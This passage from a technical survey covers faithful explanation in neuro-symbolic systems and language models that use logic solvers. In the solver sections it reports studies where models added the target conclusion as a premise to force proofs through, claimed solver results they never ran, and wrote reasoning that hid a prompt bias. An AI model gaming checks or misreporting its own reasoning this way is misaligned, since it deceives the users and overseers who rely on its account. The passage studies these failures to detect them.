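An engineer could also keep the original network and use the same rules as a surrogate, but the rules may misdescribe how the network decides. When the rules make the decision themselves, their proof describes every step from the yes/no values to the answer. Fidelity then measures how often the new system agrees with the original network, and low fidelity doesn't make the explanation false. However, the new system is less accurate than the original network.

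Padalkar and colleagues measured this trade-off on photographs of scenes and on traffic signs. They also retrained the networks with Elite BackProp, a method that makes each class strongly activate only a few filters. The size of a rule set is the total number of conditions in its rules.

| Images | Original network: accuracy | Rules: accuracy / fidelity | Rules: size | Rules after retraining: accuracy / fidelity | Rules after retraining: size |
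|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 92% / 93% | 28 | 92% / 93% | 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 84% / 85% | 49 | 86% / 87% | 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 64% / 67% | 131 | 67% / 70% | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 42% / 46% | 131 | 44% / 49% | 65 |
| 43 kinds of traffic sign | 98% | 75% / 75% | 418 | 85% / 85% | 99 |

The rules lose five percentage points of accuracy with two classes and at least 26 with ten. The smaller loss may be acceptable in return for a readable decision. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the growing loss to the yes/no values, because more classes require more filters and each threshold discards information. Retraining made the rule sets much smaller, usually with slightly better accuracy. The accuracy gain on traffic signs is uncertain because the standard deviation over five runs was 13 points.

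An older system, *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020), also turns filters into logical conditions, but uses the resulting program to approximate the network. Its rules averaged 72% accuracy and a size of 211 over these five tasks and two sets of road scenes, compared with 78% and 36 for NeSyFOLD after retraining. ERIC can approximate several layers of filters, not just the last, but Townsend and colleagues report that it loses more information as the approximations build on each other.

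Later versions of NeSyFOLD are designed to reduce the loss. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) first groups filters that produce similar grids. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (2025), Padalkar, Lee and colleagues push the filters towards yes/no values during training, so that the thresholds discard less. They report rule sets that are on average 53% smaller than those from earlier methods, and an accuracy gap to the original network of about 3%.

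Sawant and Krejčí also describe NeSyViT, which extends the approach to vision transformers. These networks spread information more widely than convolutional ones, so individual parts are less likely to detect a single object. NeSyViT replaces the final layer with one trained so that few nodes are active and node values are close to 0 or 1. One of its rules classifies an image as a bathroom if it contains no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. The rule may be a faithful explanation, but few people would find it plausible, since it also fits a photograph of a beach.

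### The decision boundary and the computation

Sawant and Krejčí caution that extracted rules often approximate a network's decision boundary (where its answer changes from one class to another) rather than describe its internal computation. They mention NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT in this context. Their caution applies to ERIC, and to using NeSyFOLD's rules to explain the original network's decision. It does not apply in the same way when NeSyFOLD's rules make the decision, because they are then part of the computation.

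Even then, the rules cover only the last part of the network. The scene experiments used a network called VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by three others. NeSyFOLD replaces those three, so its proof begins after 13 layers of opaque computation.

Sawant and Krejčí discuss a related problem with tools that imitate a single layer of a language model. Such a tool can predict the layer's output accurately by a different mechanism and then fail on unfamiliar inputs. One proposed remedy is to train the tool to match both the layer's output and how that output changes when the input changes slightly.

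### How filters get their names

The rule learner identifies filters only by number, as in "filter 54 is active and filter 3 is not". NeSyFOLD names a filter by taking the ten images that activate it most strongly and keeping only the regions where the filter responds. It then compares those regions with images in which people have outlined every object. For each kind of object, it calculates the share of the filter's region that the object covers, then adds up and rescales these shares to get a score. If the scores are 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, and the engineer allows a margin of 0.1, it names the filter "cabinets1 door1".

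Padalkar and colleagues checked the names against test images that the system had classified correctly. They counted a name as right if at least one of the objects in it was visible in the filter's region. Names did better when the margin was wider, but a wider margin also adds more objects to each name, which makes the test easier to pass.

Naming a filter after its ten strongest images can also mislead because the rule uses the filter in many images where it responds less strongly. In the example above, the threshold of 9.5 is slightly below the average of 10, so the filter might count as active in about half of all images. In the car, a filter's ten strongest images might all show red traffic lights, although shop signs also push it over the threshold. The system would then call the filter red_light, and the proof would cite a red light on streets that have none. Renaming the filter would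 correct the text but would not change any decision.

A filter may also have no simple name. Lee and colleagues describe methods that name filters with logical combinations, such as "water or river, but not blue", and others that choose from 20,000 common English words using a model that compares images and text. Some researchers found that a combination of filters represents an object better than any single one. Naming is easier in a small system such as *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), which learns rules about three-by-three grids where handwritten digits stand for X, O and blank squares. After training, the researchers match each of the network's three outputs to the kind of square it consistently responds to, and use these names in the rules.

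Concept induction uses background knowledge to name what a filter detects. A program receives two groups of images, those that activate the filter strongly and those that don't, along with labels for the objects in them and an ontology. It searches for a description that fits as many images as possible in the first group and as few as possible in the second. Suppose each group has ten images. In the first, six show red traffic lights and four show brake lights. In the second, three show green traffic lights and seven show no lights. If the ontology classes red traffic lights and brake lights as red lamps, the description "red lamp" fits every image in the first group and none in the second.

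| Description | Strong images it fits | Weak images it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Red traffic light | 6 | 0 |
| Traffic light | 6 | 3 |
| Red lamp | 10 | 0 |

The best description is "red lamp", although nobody gave any of the images that label. From it, the engineer could see that the filter doesn't distinguish a traffic light from the brake lights of the car in front. In 2017, Sarker and colleagues proposed using ontologies in a similar way to explain a network's outputs. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite object that this approach describes only the network's input-output behavior and requires labels for the relevant symbols. Applying the method to a filter brings the explanation closer to the internal computation, but it still depends on the labels. If nobody had labelled the brake lights, the best available name would have been "red traffic light".

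### A new rule for every image

NeSyFOLD's yes/no values discard a lot of information, which is one reason for its lower accuracy. In *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) tried to keep this information without giving up readable rules. For each symbol, their Deep Concept Reasoner receives a score between 0 and 1 and an embedding, which is a list of hidden features. It uses the embeddings to write a rule and the scores to evaluate it.

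For each possible answer, one small network estimates from a symbol's embedding whether the symbol is relevant. Another estimates whether the rule should require it to be true or false. The system joins the relevant conditions with "and", and the truth of the answer is

y = min over all symbols i of max(1 − rᵢ, ℓᵢ).

Here rᵢ is the relevance of symbol i, and ℓᵢ is the symbol's score if the rule requires it to be true, or 1 minus that score if the rule requires it to be false. An irrelevant symbol has rᵢ = 0, so its term is 1 and cannot lower the minimum. In practice, both the relevance and the estimate of whether the rule requires the symbol to be true or false can lie between 0 and 1.

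With scores of 0.9 for red_light and 0.2 for pedestrian, the system might write the rule "stop if red_light". The red_light term is 0.9 and the unused pedestrian term is 1, so "stop" gets 0.9 and the car stops. Suppose a police officer then waves traffic through the red light and the two scores stay the same. The embedding of red_light may also contain information about the officer, whose arm is in front of the light. The system could then write "stop if pedestrian" instead, which gives "stop" a value of 0.2, and the car goes.

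The explanation would be that the car stops only for a pedestrian and there isn't one. The system did evaluate that rule, but the explanation leaves out why the red light no longer counted. A rule can require each of the two symbols to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, which makes eight rules with at least one condition. For scores of 0.9 and 0.2, three of these rules give "stop" more than 0.5 and five give it less. The choice of rule can therefore settle the action before the system uses any score. This is a form of leakage, and rounding the scores would not prevent it, because the choice of rule carries the extra information.

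Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the embeddings may hold more information than the scores. In their experiments, their system's area under the curve was up to about 25% higher than that of other readable models, and the advantage was greatest on tasks designed so that the scores lacked necessary information. In one of these tasks, the system learned from one set of facial attributes and was tested on a partly different set, with related attributes such as beards and moustaches. The other readable models did little better than chance. The improvement depends on information that the rules don't state.

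The rules are more convincing when the symbols fully determine the answer. On sums of two handwritten digits, the Deep Concept Reasoner was right 97.4% of the time, compared with 97.2% for DeepProbLog and 98.0% for Logic Tensor Networks, whose programmers supplied the rules of addition. The Deep Concept Reasoner learned, for example, that a total of 17 requires a 9 and an 8 in either order. It also recovered the correct rules for XOR.

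To describe the system as a whole, Barbiero and colleagues collect the rules for each answer from the training images and join them with "or". For the car, this could produce "stop for a red light or a pedestrian", which is wrong for the images with an officer. They acknowledge that a combined rule may not match the system's exact reasoning.

They also flipped the most relevant symbols one by one and found that the system's confidence soon fell. This supports the claim that the scores matter once the system has a rule. To examine how the system chooses the rule, an engineer could look for pairs of images with the same scores but different rules. The scores cannot explain the difference, so she would look for another cause in the images, such as the officer.

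### Returning the result to the network

In the Deep Concept Reasoner, the rule at least produces the final answer. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, send the result of a rule back into a language model, whose later layers produce the answer.

Suppose a user asks the model for 47 × 36. At a chosen layer, an encoder turns the model's hidden features into a symbolic vector, a list of numbers from which a program can retrieve named items such as the type of problem and the two factors. The program identifies the problem as multiplication, selects a Python function for that type and uses it to calculate 1,692. It writes the result into a new symbolic vector. A decoder turns this vector back into hidden features, and the model continues from there.

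The returned features can disrupt the model's ongoing computation. Dhanraj and Eliasmith first train the decoder to reconstruct hidden features from symbolic vectors, but features that represent a finished solution may not be what the later layers need at that point. They therefore train the decoder further, until its output fits the rest of the computation. This improves the model's answers, but the returned features may no longer represent the number 1,692 in any simple way.

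The stated rule, "47 × 36 = 1,692", covers only the calculation between the encoder and the later layers. If the encoder misreads 47 as 41, the function correctly returns 1,476 for the wrong problem. The later layers may combine the result with other hidden features, including the model's estimate of the answer. A model that can multiply these numbers unaided might output 1,692 whether or not it used the function's result.

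An engineer can check this by replacing the result with a wrong one, such as 1,700, before the decoder receives it. If the model answers "1,700", the returned result determined the answer. If it still answers "1,692", the model produced the answer without using the returned result, and the calculation explains at most why the number is correct. A car with this design would need the same check, because the network's later layers might not use the reasoner's result.

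## Language models that hand problems to a solver

A language model can also hand a problem to a solver, a reasoner separate from the network that handles a general class of problems, such as deciding whether several formulas can all be true at once. The model translates a question into logical formulas or a program, the solver computes the answer, and the model or a fixed rule puts the result into ordinary language. The solver receives the formulas or program as text, so people can read exactly what it started from.

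The solver's steps explain the system's answer only if the system returned the solver's result, and they are relevant to the user's question only if the formulas mean the same as the question. Either condition can fail without an error message.

### From a puzzle to a proof

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) gives an example roughly like this. "Black Mirror" is a Netflix show. If a Netflix show is popular, Karen binge-watches it. She downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. She doesn't download "Black Mirror". Is "Black Mirror" popular?

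The language model GPT-4 translated the puzzle into formulas. In shortened form, they are:

1. ∀x (netflix(x) ∧ popular(x) → watches(x))
2. ∀x (netflix(x) ∧ watches(x) ⇔ downloads(x))
3. netflix(black_mirror)
4. ¬downloads(black_mirror)

Here ∀x means "for every x" and → means "if … then". The statement to test is popular(black_mirror). Given premises P and a statement H, a solver can find the answer with two checks.

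| Can P and H be true together? | Can P and ¬H be true together? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| No | No | None, because the premises contradict each other |

If "Black Mirror" is popular, then Karen watches it (formulas 1 and 3) and therefore downloads it (formula 2). Formula 4 rules this out, so P and H can't both be true. The premises are consistent on their own, so the answer is "false", and the system replies that "Black Mirror" is not popular. GPT-4 chose the formulas, and the solver alone derived the answer from them.

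### The first systems

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had proposed a similar division of work a few months earlier in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes their design as one in which the model translates the question into a symbolic language, which may be Python, the logic language Datalog or the planning language PDDL. A separate program then solves the translated question and can show its steps.

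A Python program usually contains the steps of the solution, so the language model still has to plan them. In Logic-LM, the model only describes the problem, and the solver searches for a solution. Pan and colleagues chose a solver for each kind of problem, such as Prover9 for puzzles like Karen's and Z3 for questions from a law school admission test. If the solver rejected a formula, the model could revise it using the error message.

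With GPT-4, Logic-LM correctly answered 78.9% of the questions in FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, compared with 70.6% when GPT-4 reasoned in writing without a solver. On PrOntoQA, a simpler set of computer-generated problems, Logic-LM scored 83.2%, compared with 98.8% for written reasoning. These figures are from 2023, and newer models make far fewer syntax errors in their formulas.

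The solver's proof describes how the solver got from the formulas to its result even when the translation is wrong, although the proof is then about a different question. Pan and colleagues argue more narrowly that the reasoning is sure to be faithful as long as the translation is correct.

### A translation that changes the question

GPT-4's translation of the puzzle contains a small error. Formula 2 implies that everything Karen downloads is a Netflix show, but the original sentence is only about Netflix shows. A better translation is ∀x (netflix(x) → (watches(x) ⇔ downloads(x))). The error doesn't affect the answer about "Black Mirror". But if we added to the puzzle that Karen downloads a podcast, the solver would prove that the podcast is a Netflix show.

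*Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists other mistakes that can lead a solver to the wrong result. A model may leave out ∀, invent a premise or use two names for the same thing, such as "like" and "likes", which a solver treats as unrelated. Suppose someone is on the road and there is no red light. The model translates the car's rule using the symbol pedestrian but records the person as person_ahead. In ordinary logic, the solver can't prove whether the car must stop, because nothing determines whether pedestrian is true. In a logic programming language, anything the program can't derive counts as false, so the program derives "go" and the car drives towards the person, even though the proof is valid.

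Mathematical statements can lose conditions in the same way. *Sage* (2026) describes a translation that drops the requirement that a solution be the smallest one. For example, "12 is the smallest even number above 10" might become "there is an even number above 10", which could be proved by citing 14. Lean, a proof assistant that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions, would accept a proof of the weaker statement.

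*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) explains that researchers usually report how many translations the solver can run and how many of those lead to the right answer. The first can improve without the second. When GPT-4 revised its FOLIO formulas using error messages, the share that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran went from 80.4% to 79.9%. An error message can point to a missing bracket, but it can't show whether a formula matches the meaning of the original sentence, because the solver has no access to that meaning.

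More recent models rarely have trouble with the grammar. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. When the models wrote the formulas and the proof together, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the results. When the models were free to choose their answer, 85% to 87% of the accepted results were correct on FOLIO and 70% to 72% on a second set, Multi-LogiEval.

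These accuracy figures don't measure how good the translations are. A flawed translation can lead to the right answer, as in Karen's case, and the test can count an answer as wrong even when the translation is good. Kim and colleagues had another language model examine 124 wrong answers with valid proofs, and it judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. Some of the problems were faulty, including eight in FOLIO that had contradictory premises or a wrong official answer.

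Translation is especially difficult when the text relies on unstated assumptions. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in confidentiality agreements. One clause covers all disclosed information, whatever form it is disclosed or recorded in. Most readers would conclude that this can include spoken information, but a solver can't derive that without a premise that speech is one of those forms. When the researchers relabelled a set of examples according to strict logic, they changed 71 conclusions to "neutral" that had previously counted as following from the contract. Trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

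Nobody has a fully reliable automatic check for translations. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) points out that one sentence can have several correct translations, so comparing a formula with a single reference answer isn't enough. A common alternative is to have one language model translate the formula back into ordinary language and another compare the result with the original sentence.

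*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) also translates that text back into a formula. A solver then checks whether the initial and final formulas are equivalent. If they are not, the meaning changed somewhere. But if the initial formula omits a condition and the later steps preserve that formula's meaning, the two will still match. The method therefore also compares the texts separately.

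### Fitting the formulas to an answer

A language model may also choose an answer first and then write formulas that lead to it. In the car, for example, it could add "stop" as a premise. The solver would correctly derive "stop", but the derivation would use neither the traffic rule nor the scene.

Kim and colleagues tried to provoke models into fitting formulas to answers. They told each model to prove that a statement was true and, in a separate run, that it was false, and allowed it to report failure. If the premises are consistent and the translation is faithful, at most one of the proofs can succeed. The models reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. Both proofs succeeded for only 7 to 11 of the 203 FOLIO problems, depending on the model and the prompt, and for at most four after the researchers excluded faulty problems. The researchers found no evidence that the models did this systematically,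 although they warn that their tests could miss some cases.

The results were different when Kim and colleagues split the task into two stages. The model first wrote the formulas and then had to prove the result without changing them, but GPT-5 added premises anyway in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 additions they analyzed, 59 were the conclusion it was supposed to prove. On problems where GPT-5 added a premise in only some runs, those runs took more attempts on average than the others (2.06 compared with 1.31). This suggests that it tended to add premises after failing to find a proof.

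Such additions are easy to find by comparing the formulas from the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed its formulas between stages, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first stage, which this comparison can't reveal. In one problem, a premise was about a win at a place, the conclusion was about a win at the event held there, and no premise connected the two. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event. Its written reasoning included a remark that this would make the theorem trivial, but it used the translation anyway and answered "true". GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, found no proof and added the conclusion as a premise, but then answered "uncertain". Lean accepted both models' proofs.

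### When the reply is not the solver's result

Even a perfect translation doesn't explain an answer that the solver didn't produce. When a solver couldn't run GPT-4's formulas, Logic-LM fell back on the model's own written reasoning. On the law school questions, the solver could run only 32.6% of the translations before any revision, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer. The solver therefore got about 20% of all the questions right. The full system got 43.0% right, so more than half of its correct answers came from the fallback. A user who assumed that every answer had a proof behind it would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time.

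A model may also claim to have used a solver that it never ran. Wang and colleagues had five models translate contract clauses into formulas and told them to classify each conclusion by running the solver. The researchers then ran the Z3 solver on the formulas themselves. They found that all five models reported results that conflicted with the solver's without having carried out the formal reasoning, which they call "scope laundering".

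| Model | Accuracy of the answer the model reported | Accuracy of Z3's result | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 8.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1% | 48.3% | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 42.1% | 16.5 |

If both columns cover the same examples, the gap is the minimum share of examples for which Z3's result was different or missing, and the true share may be much larger. The exact figures need some caution because the percentages of correct answers and errors that Wang and colleagues list for DeepSeek's reported answers add up to about 110%.

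Every model's reported answers were more accurate than Z3's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unstated assumptions that the models supplied but didn't write into the formulas. Someone who only wants an answer may reasonably prefer the model's, but the formulas don't explain that answer, because the solver derives a different one from them.

A model can also misreport a result it has received from the solver. Some solvers supply a certificate, a record that lets another program check the result. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* that the certificate doesn't cover the model's report of that result. With neutral prompts, four of the five small models they tested always reported the result correctly, and the fifth reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. When a fixed rule can turn the result into an answer, the system can easily prevent this error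 by printing that answer without involving the model.

### Certifying an answer and explaining how the system found it

The equation 83 × 97 = 8,051 proves that 8,051 is not prime. A reader can check the multiplication but can't tell from it how the writer found the factors. The writer might have tried one prime after another, or noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and the proof is valid either way.

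Lean proofs have the same limitation. Marra and colleagues cite AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical statements, as a prominent example of combining neural networks with symbolic tools. Its network helps find the proof, and Lean checks it. The finished proof shows that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but not which attempts failed or why the network favored one step over another. A complete log of the search would include the failed attempts but not those reasons.

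A solver such as Prover9 finds the proof itself. The finished proof may omit dead ends, but an engineer can record the whole search and trace every choice to the solver's code. The system can then provide both a certificate and an account of how it found the answer.

How much this matters depends on what someone wants to know. A mathematician who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, provided that the formal statement means what she intended. An investigator who wants to know why a car stopped needs more than a proof that the traffic rule required it, because the network may have proposed stopping in response to brake lights, as in the systems with a reasoner beside the network. The proof can explain why the system allowed the stop only if the car acts solely on proposals that pass the check, and even then it doesn't explain why the network proposed stopping.

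### A solver's trace and a model's written reasoning

A solver can use only the formulas it has received and the results it has derived from them. A language model's written reasoning can look much like a solver's trace, with numbered steps that lead to a conclusion, but the same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, and its hidden features can influence the answer without appearing in the text. Yang therefore argues that intervening on the written steps is an unreliable way to control a model.

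The written steps can still affect the answer, because the model processes them as input for what it writes next. In early experiments that the 2024 survey describes, researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. The results varied widely, and larger models tended to be less faithful. Other researchers gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (a). Huang and Deng report that biased prompts like this reduced accuracy by as much as a third, and that the models justified their wrong answers without mentioning the bias. They also cite a later experiment on models trained to reason at length, in which the models named the true cause of their answer as little as 25% of the time for some kinds of hint.

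*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) tests whether people or programs can recognize unfaithful reasoning in individual answers. It distinguishes reasoning that a model writes to justify an answer it has already reached from reasoning with contradictions or abrupt jumps. A chain of thought that contains a mistake can still count as faithful if the model relied on that mistake. This is sensible, since an engineer needs an accurate account of an error to correct it.

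In an example from Kim and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 translated a question about a design by Max into one about a design that Max adores. The answer in its written reasoning was "uncertain", but its final answer was "true". The correct answer was "false". The language model that checked the translations did not detect the change of meaning.

A model's written reasoning can still be useful for the part of the process that a solver's trace doesn't cover. In the problem about the win at an event, DeepSeek-R1's text showed that it had considered another translation, which the Lean proof could not show. An engineer can treat such a remark as a clue and test it. Stan and colleagues list verifying model-written explanations among the field's open problems.

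### Labelling the parts of an explanation

An explanation that combines a solver's proof with a model's text can make the text seem as reliable as the proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* proposes labelling each part by how reliable it is. Its main example is quality control in drug manufacturing. When inspectors find a contaminated raw material, the company must classify the problem, investigate its cause, correct it and obtain approval, in a prescribed order.

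In the proposed design, a formal model of this process determines which step comes next, and a language model carries it out. To classify the severity, the language model receives a description of the contamination, relevant company procedures and data on earlier cases, and must answer "minor", "major" or "critical". Software then checks that the answer is one of these three words and that a critical case leads to a report to the regulator. If either check fails, the language model tries again. The explanation for an auditor would have three parts.

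| Auditor's question | Source of the explanation | How far one can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the system classify the severity at this point? | The process model and its record of completed steps | It is faithful by construction |
| Why did it choose "minor"? | The language model's written reasons and the evidence it cites | It may not describe the computation |
| Did the answer meet the formal requirements? | The record of the software's checks | It is reliable for the requirements that the software checked |

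The labels would draw the auditor's attention to the choice of "minor", where a mistake could matter most. The software would accept that word even if the contamination were dangerous. According to the proposal, the most useful requirements, such as that a correction addresses the real cause of a problem, are the hardest to check formally. The proposal is a research agenda, and there is no demonstration yet that the design works in practice.

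The same kind of label would suit a language model with a solver. In the car example, the system could label "there is a pedestrian, and the rule requires a stop for pedestrians" as the language model's translation and "therefore stop" as the solver's result. It would also need a label for answers that the language model produced after the solver failed.

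## Testing whether an explanation follows the decision path

If the car stopped because red_light was true, it should go when red_light is false and everything else stays the same. An engineer can check this with an intervention, setting the red_light score to 0 by hand without changing the camera image, then running the rest of the system.

### Setting one symbol to zero

The image is again the one with scores of 0.9 for red_light and 0.2 for pedestrian. Suppose the network gives "stop" a score of 0.97 in designs where it makes the decision. For the language model, the engineer deletes the red-light fact from the formulas.

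| Design | "Stop" before | "Stop" after | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule used only in training | 0.97 | 0.97 | The reported symbols no longer fit the action |
| Reasoner that explains | 0.97 | 0.97 | The reasoner derives "go", but the car still stops |
| Reasoner that decides | 0.92 | 0.20 | The reasoner derives "go", and the car goes |
| Deep Concept Reasoner with the rule "stop if red_light" | 0.90 | 0 | The same rule now gives "go" |
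| Language model with a solver | Stop | Go, if the system returns the solver's result | The solver derives "go" |

The size of the change matters as well as its direction. In the KBANN example, training left the stop node with weights of 1.5 for red_light and 4 for brake_lights. With a red light and a braking car, the node outputs 0.97. Setting red_light to 0 lowers the output to 0.88, so the symbol has some effect, but under the original rule the output would be 0.12.

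A single test value can miss leakage. In the example with the police officer, the second model learned to stop the car only when red_light was above 0.65. Changing the score from 0.7 to 0 makes the car go, which is consistent with the explanation "it stopped for the red light". Changing it from 0.7 to 0.6 also makes the car go, although 0.6 still counts as a red light. The engineer should therefore also test values between 0 and 0.7.

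She also needs to change symbols together, because a car that meets both a red light and a pedestrian goes only if she sets both scores to 0. *LIFT* (2025) tests the steps of written reasoning one at a time and leaves joint interventions to future work. Joint interventions quickly require a lot of computation, since twenty symbols have 190 pairs and about a million possible combinations.

A good test also includes edits that should leave the decision unchanged. For the car, such an edit could change the green-light score, which the rule ignores. *Vis2State* (2026) tested both kinds of edit on programs that answer visual puzzles from symbolic descriptions. It kept each program fixed and edited only the description, once so that the right answer changed and once so that it stayed the same. The programs usually responded correctly to both edits. The test included only puzzles whose original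 versions the programs had solved, so the result may not hold for programs that make mistakes.

The same test works on a language model that writes down intermediate results before its answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a fixed procedure, such as adding up the points in a marking scheme, computes the answer from those results. The experimenter either corrects a mistake in the results or changes them so that a different answer follows, then asks the model to answer again. Because the procedure is fixed, there is exactly one correct answer after each edit.

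Other tests change only the input, not the internal values. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asks a model what it would answer if an input, such as an image, were missing or restored, then makes that change and compares the model's actual answer with its prediction. This tests the model's account of its own behavior, but it isn't direct evidence about the internal computation. The paper acknowledges this and cites an argument that such tests establish only self-consistency.

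### Removing or isolating a step

Researchers can also remove a whole type of step. *Where Does Neural Advantage Arise in Continuous-Time Dynamic Graph Prediction?* (2026) did this with LiFTER, a neural-symbolic system that predicts the next event in a stream, such as which part of an online course a student will open next. Some of its rules describe transitions, or which event tends to follow which. On the course data, a version with only these rules did as well as the full system, while a version without them lost 23 points of average precision, a measure of how well it ranks the right answers. Transitions therefore matter a lot on this dataset, but the result doesn't show which rule produced any single prediction.

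The same study used a separate program to check LiFTER's traces, which record the facts and rules behind each prediction. The program recomputed each score from the original events without relying on the stored trace. It detected every error the researchers planted in the traces, such as missing facts or altered names. This is strong evidence that the traces match the computation.

Isolation is the reverse of removal. The engineer keeps the values of the cited part and replaces everything else with values from a different input. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses this to test circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly carry out a task. In simplified form, its measure is

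share recovered = (cited part only − nothing) / (everything − nothing),

where each term is the model's score for the answer with only those parts keeping their original values.

For the car, the replacement values can come from an empty road where both symbols score 0. When the reasoner decides, keeping only red_light gives a score of 0.90, compared with the original 0.92, so red_light recovers 98% of the score. Keeping only pedestrian gives 0.20, or 22% of the original. The shares add up to more than 100% because either symbol can stop the car. In the brake-light network, a hidden feature that detects red lights but has no weight in the decision recovers none of the score.

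### Swapping a value between two inputs

Setting a hidden feature to 0 may create a combination of values that never occurs in normal driving, so the network's response may reveal little about how it normally behaves. In 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues described a test that takes the replacement value from a second input instead. The engineer runs the network on two images and copies the features that supposedly represent red_light from one run into the other. She makes the same replacement in the rule. If the network and the rule agree after every replacement, for all the symbols, the rule is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out most of the detail but correctly describes how the named parts affect the output.

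Suppose someone claims that the brake-light network follows the traffic rule, and points to the red-light feature that has no weight. There are four kinds of scene: an empty road, a red light, a pedestrian, and both. Every red light comes with a braking car. Each scene can supply its feature to any scene, including itself, which makes 16 swaps. The network agrees with the rule in 12 of them and fails in these four:

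| Scene the network processes | Scene that supplies the red-light feature | Rule | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | Red light | Stop | Go |
| Empty road | Red light and pedestrian | Stop | Go |
| Red light | Empty road | Go | Stop |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Go | Stop |

A feature with no effect therefore passes 75% of the tests. It fails only on the four swaps that change the rule's answer, so the engineer should report results on those swaps separately.

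Sawant and Krejčí describe interventions of this kind as part of a cycle. Researchers divide a network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, test it, and revise it if it fails. After enough revisions, a wrong hypothesis may pass by luck, so the last test should use images not used in earlier tests.

### Editing the facts behind an explanation

If a trace correctly records why a system made a prediction, it should also help someone find a way to change that prediction. Yu and Ha (2026), in *From Explanations to Interventions*, used traces for this purpose with LiFTER and TLogic. TLogic applies learned rules to dated facts, such as which politician consulted whom, and combines the scores of several rules in the same way that 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.92. The method works roughly like this:

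1. It takes the system's prediction and an alternative that the system ranked second, fifth or tenth.
2. It finds the facts that supported the prediction and the conditions that the alternative failed to meet.
3. It turns these into edits of past facts, such as deleting an event or changing its date.
4. It runs the unchanged system on the edited history, with at most two edits at a time. An edit succeeds only if the chosen alternative now comes first.

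In one case, TLogic had to predict whom the Egyptian president Abdel Fattah el-Sisi would consult on September 28, 2018. It ranked Moon Jae-in first and the correct answer, Benjamin Netanyahu, ninth. The history recorded that Netanyahu had expressed an intention to meet el-Sisi on September 24. Changing the date of this fact to September 27 put Netanyahu first, while changing it to September 25 or 26 left him ninth.

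Yu and Ha compared these edits with others generated by varying the participants, dates and types of relation, without using traces. Each method could propose up to 32 single edits.

| Data | System | Success without traces | Success with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | LiFTER | 8.7% | 22.3% |
| Reddit | LiFTER | 7.7% | 34.3% |
| MOOC (online courses) | LiFTER | 33.7% | 68.3% |
| LastFM (music) | LiFTER | 28.3% | 50.3% |
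| ICEWS14 (political events) | TLogic | 14.7% | 74.7% |
| ICEWS18 (political events) | TLogic | 8.0% | 91.3% |

This is good evidence that the traces contain information about what the predictions depend on, because traces unrelated to the computation would probably have been a poor guide to which edits change a prediction. But it is only indirect evidence that the traces are faithful, because Yu and Ha edited the facts that a trace cites rather than the trace itself, and they list faithful traces among the method's requirements. A failed search doesn't show that a trace is wrong, since changing the prediction may take more than two edits.

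Knowing why a system made one prediction is also usually not enough to make it produce a particular alternative prediction. In a smaller search, edits based only on the original prediction's trace succeeded in 13.6% of cases for LiFTER and 3.2% for TLogic. Adding information about the alternative raised the success rates to 44.8% for LiFTER and 74.8% for TLogic.

Many of the successful edits were also unusual. In another comparison, 1,039 of 1,800 searches succeeded, but only 338 still succeeded when edits could introduce only combinations of participants and relation that had occurred before. A system's response to an event unlike any in its data may be poor evidence of how it responds to ordinary events.

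### Do modules do what their names say?

Some systems divide a decision among several small networks with readable names. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether each part did the job in its name. They studied neural module networks, which turn a question or statement into a program of learned modules. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

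equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

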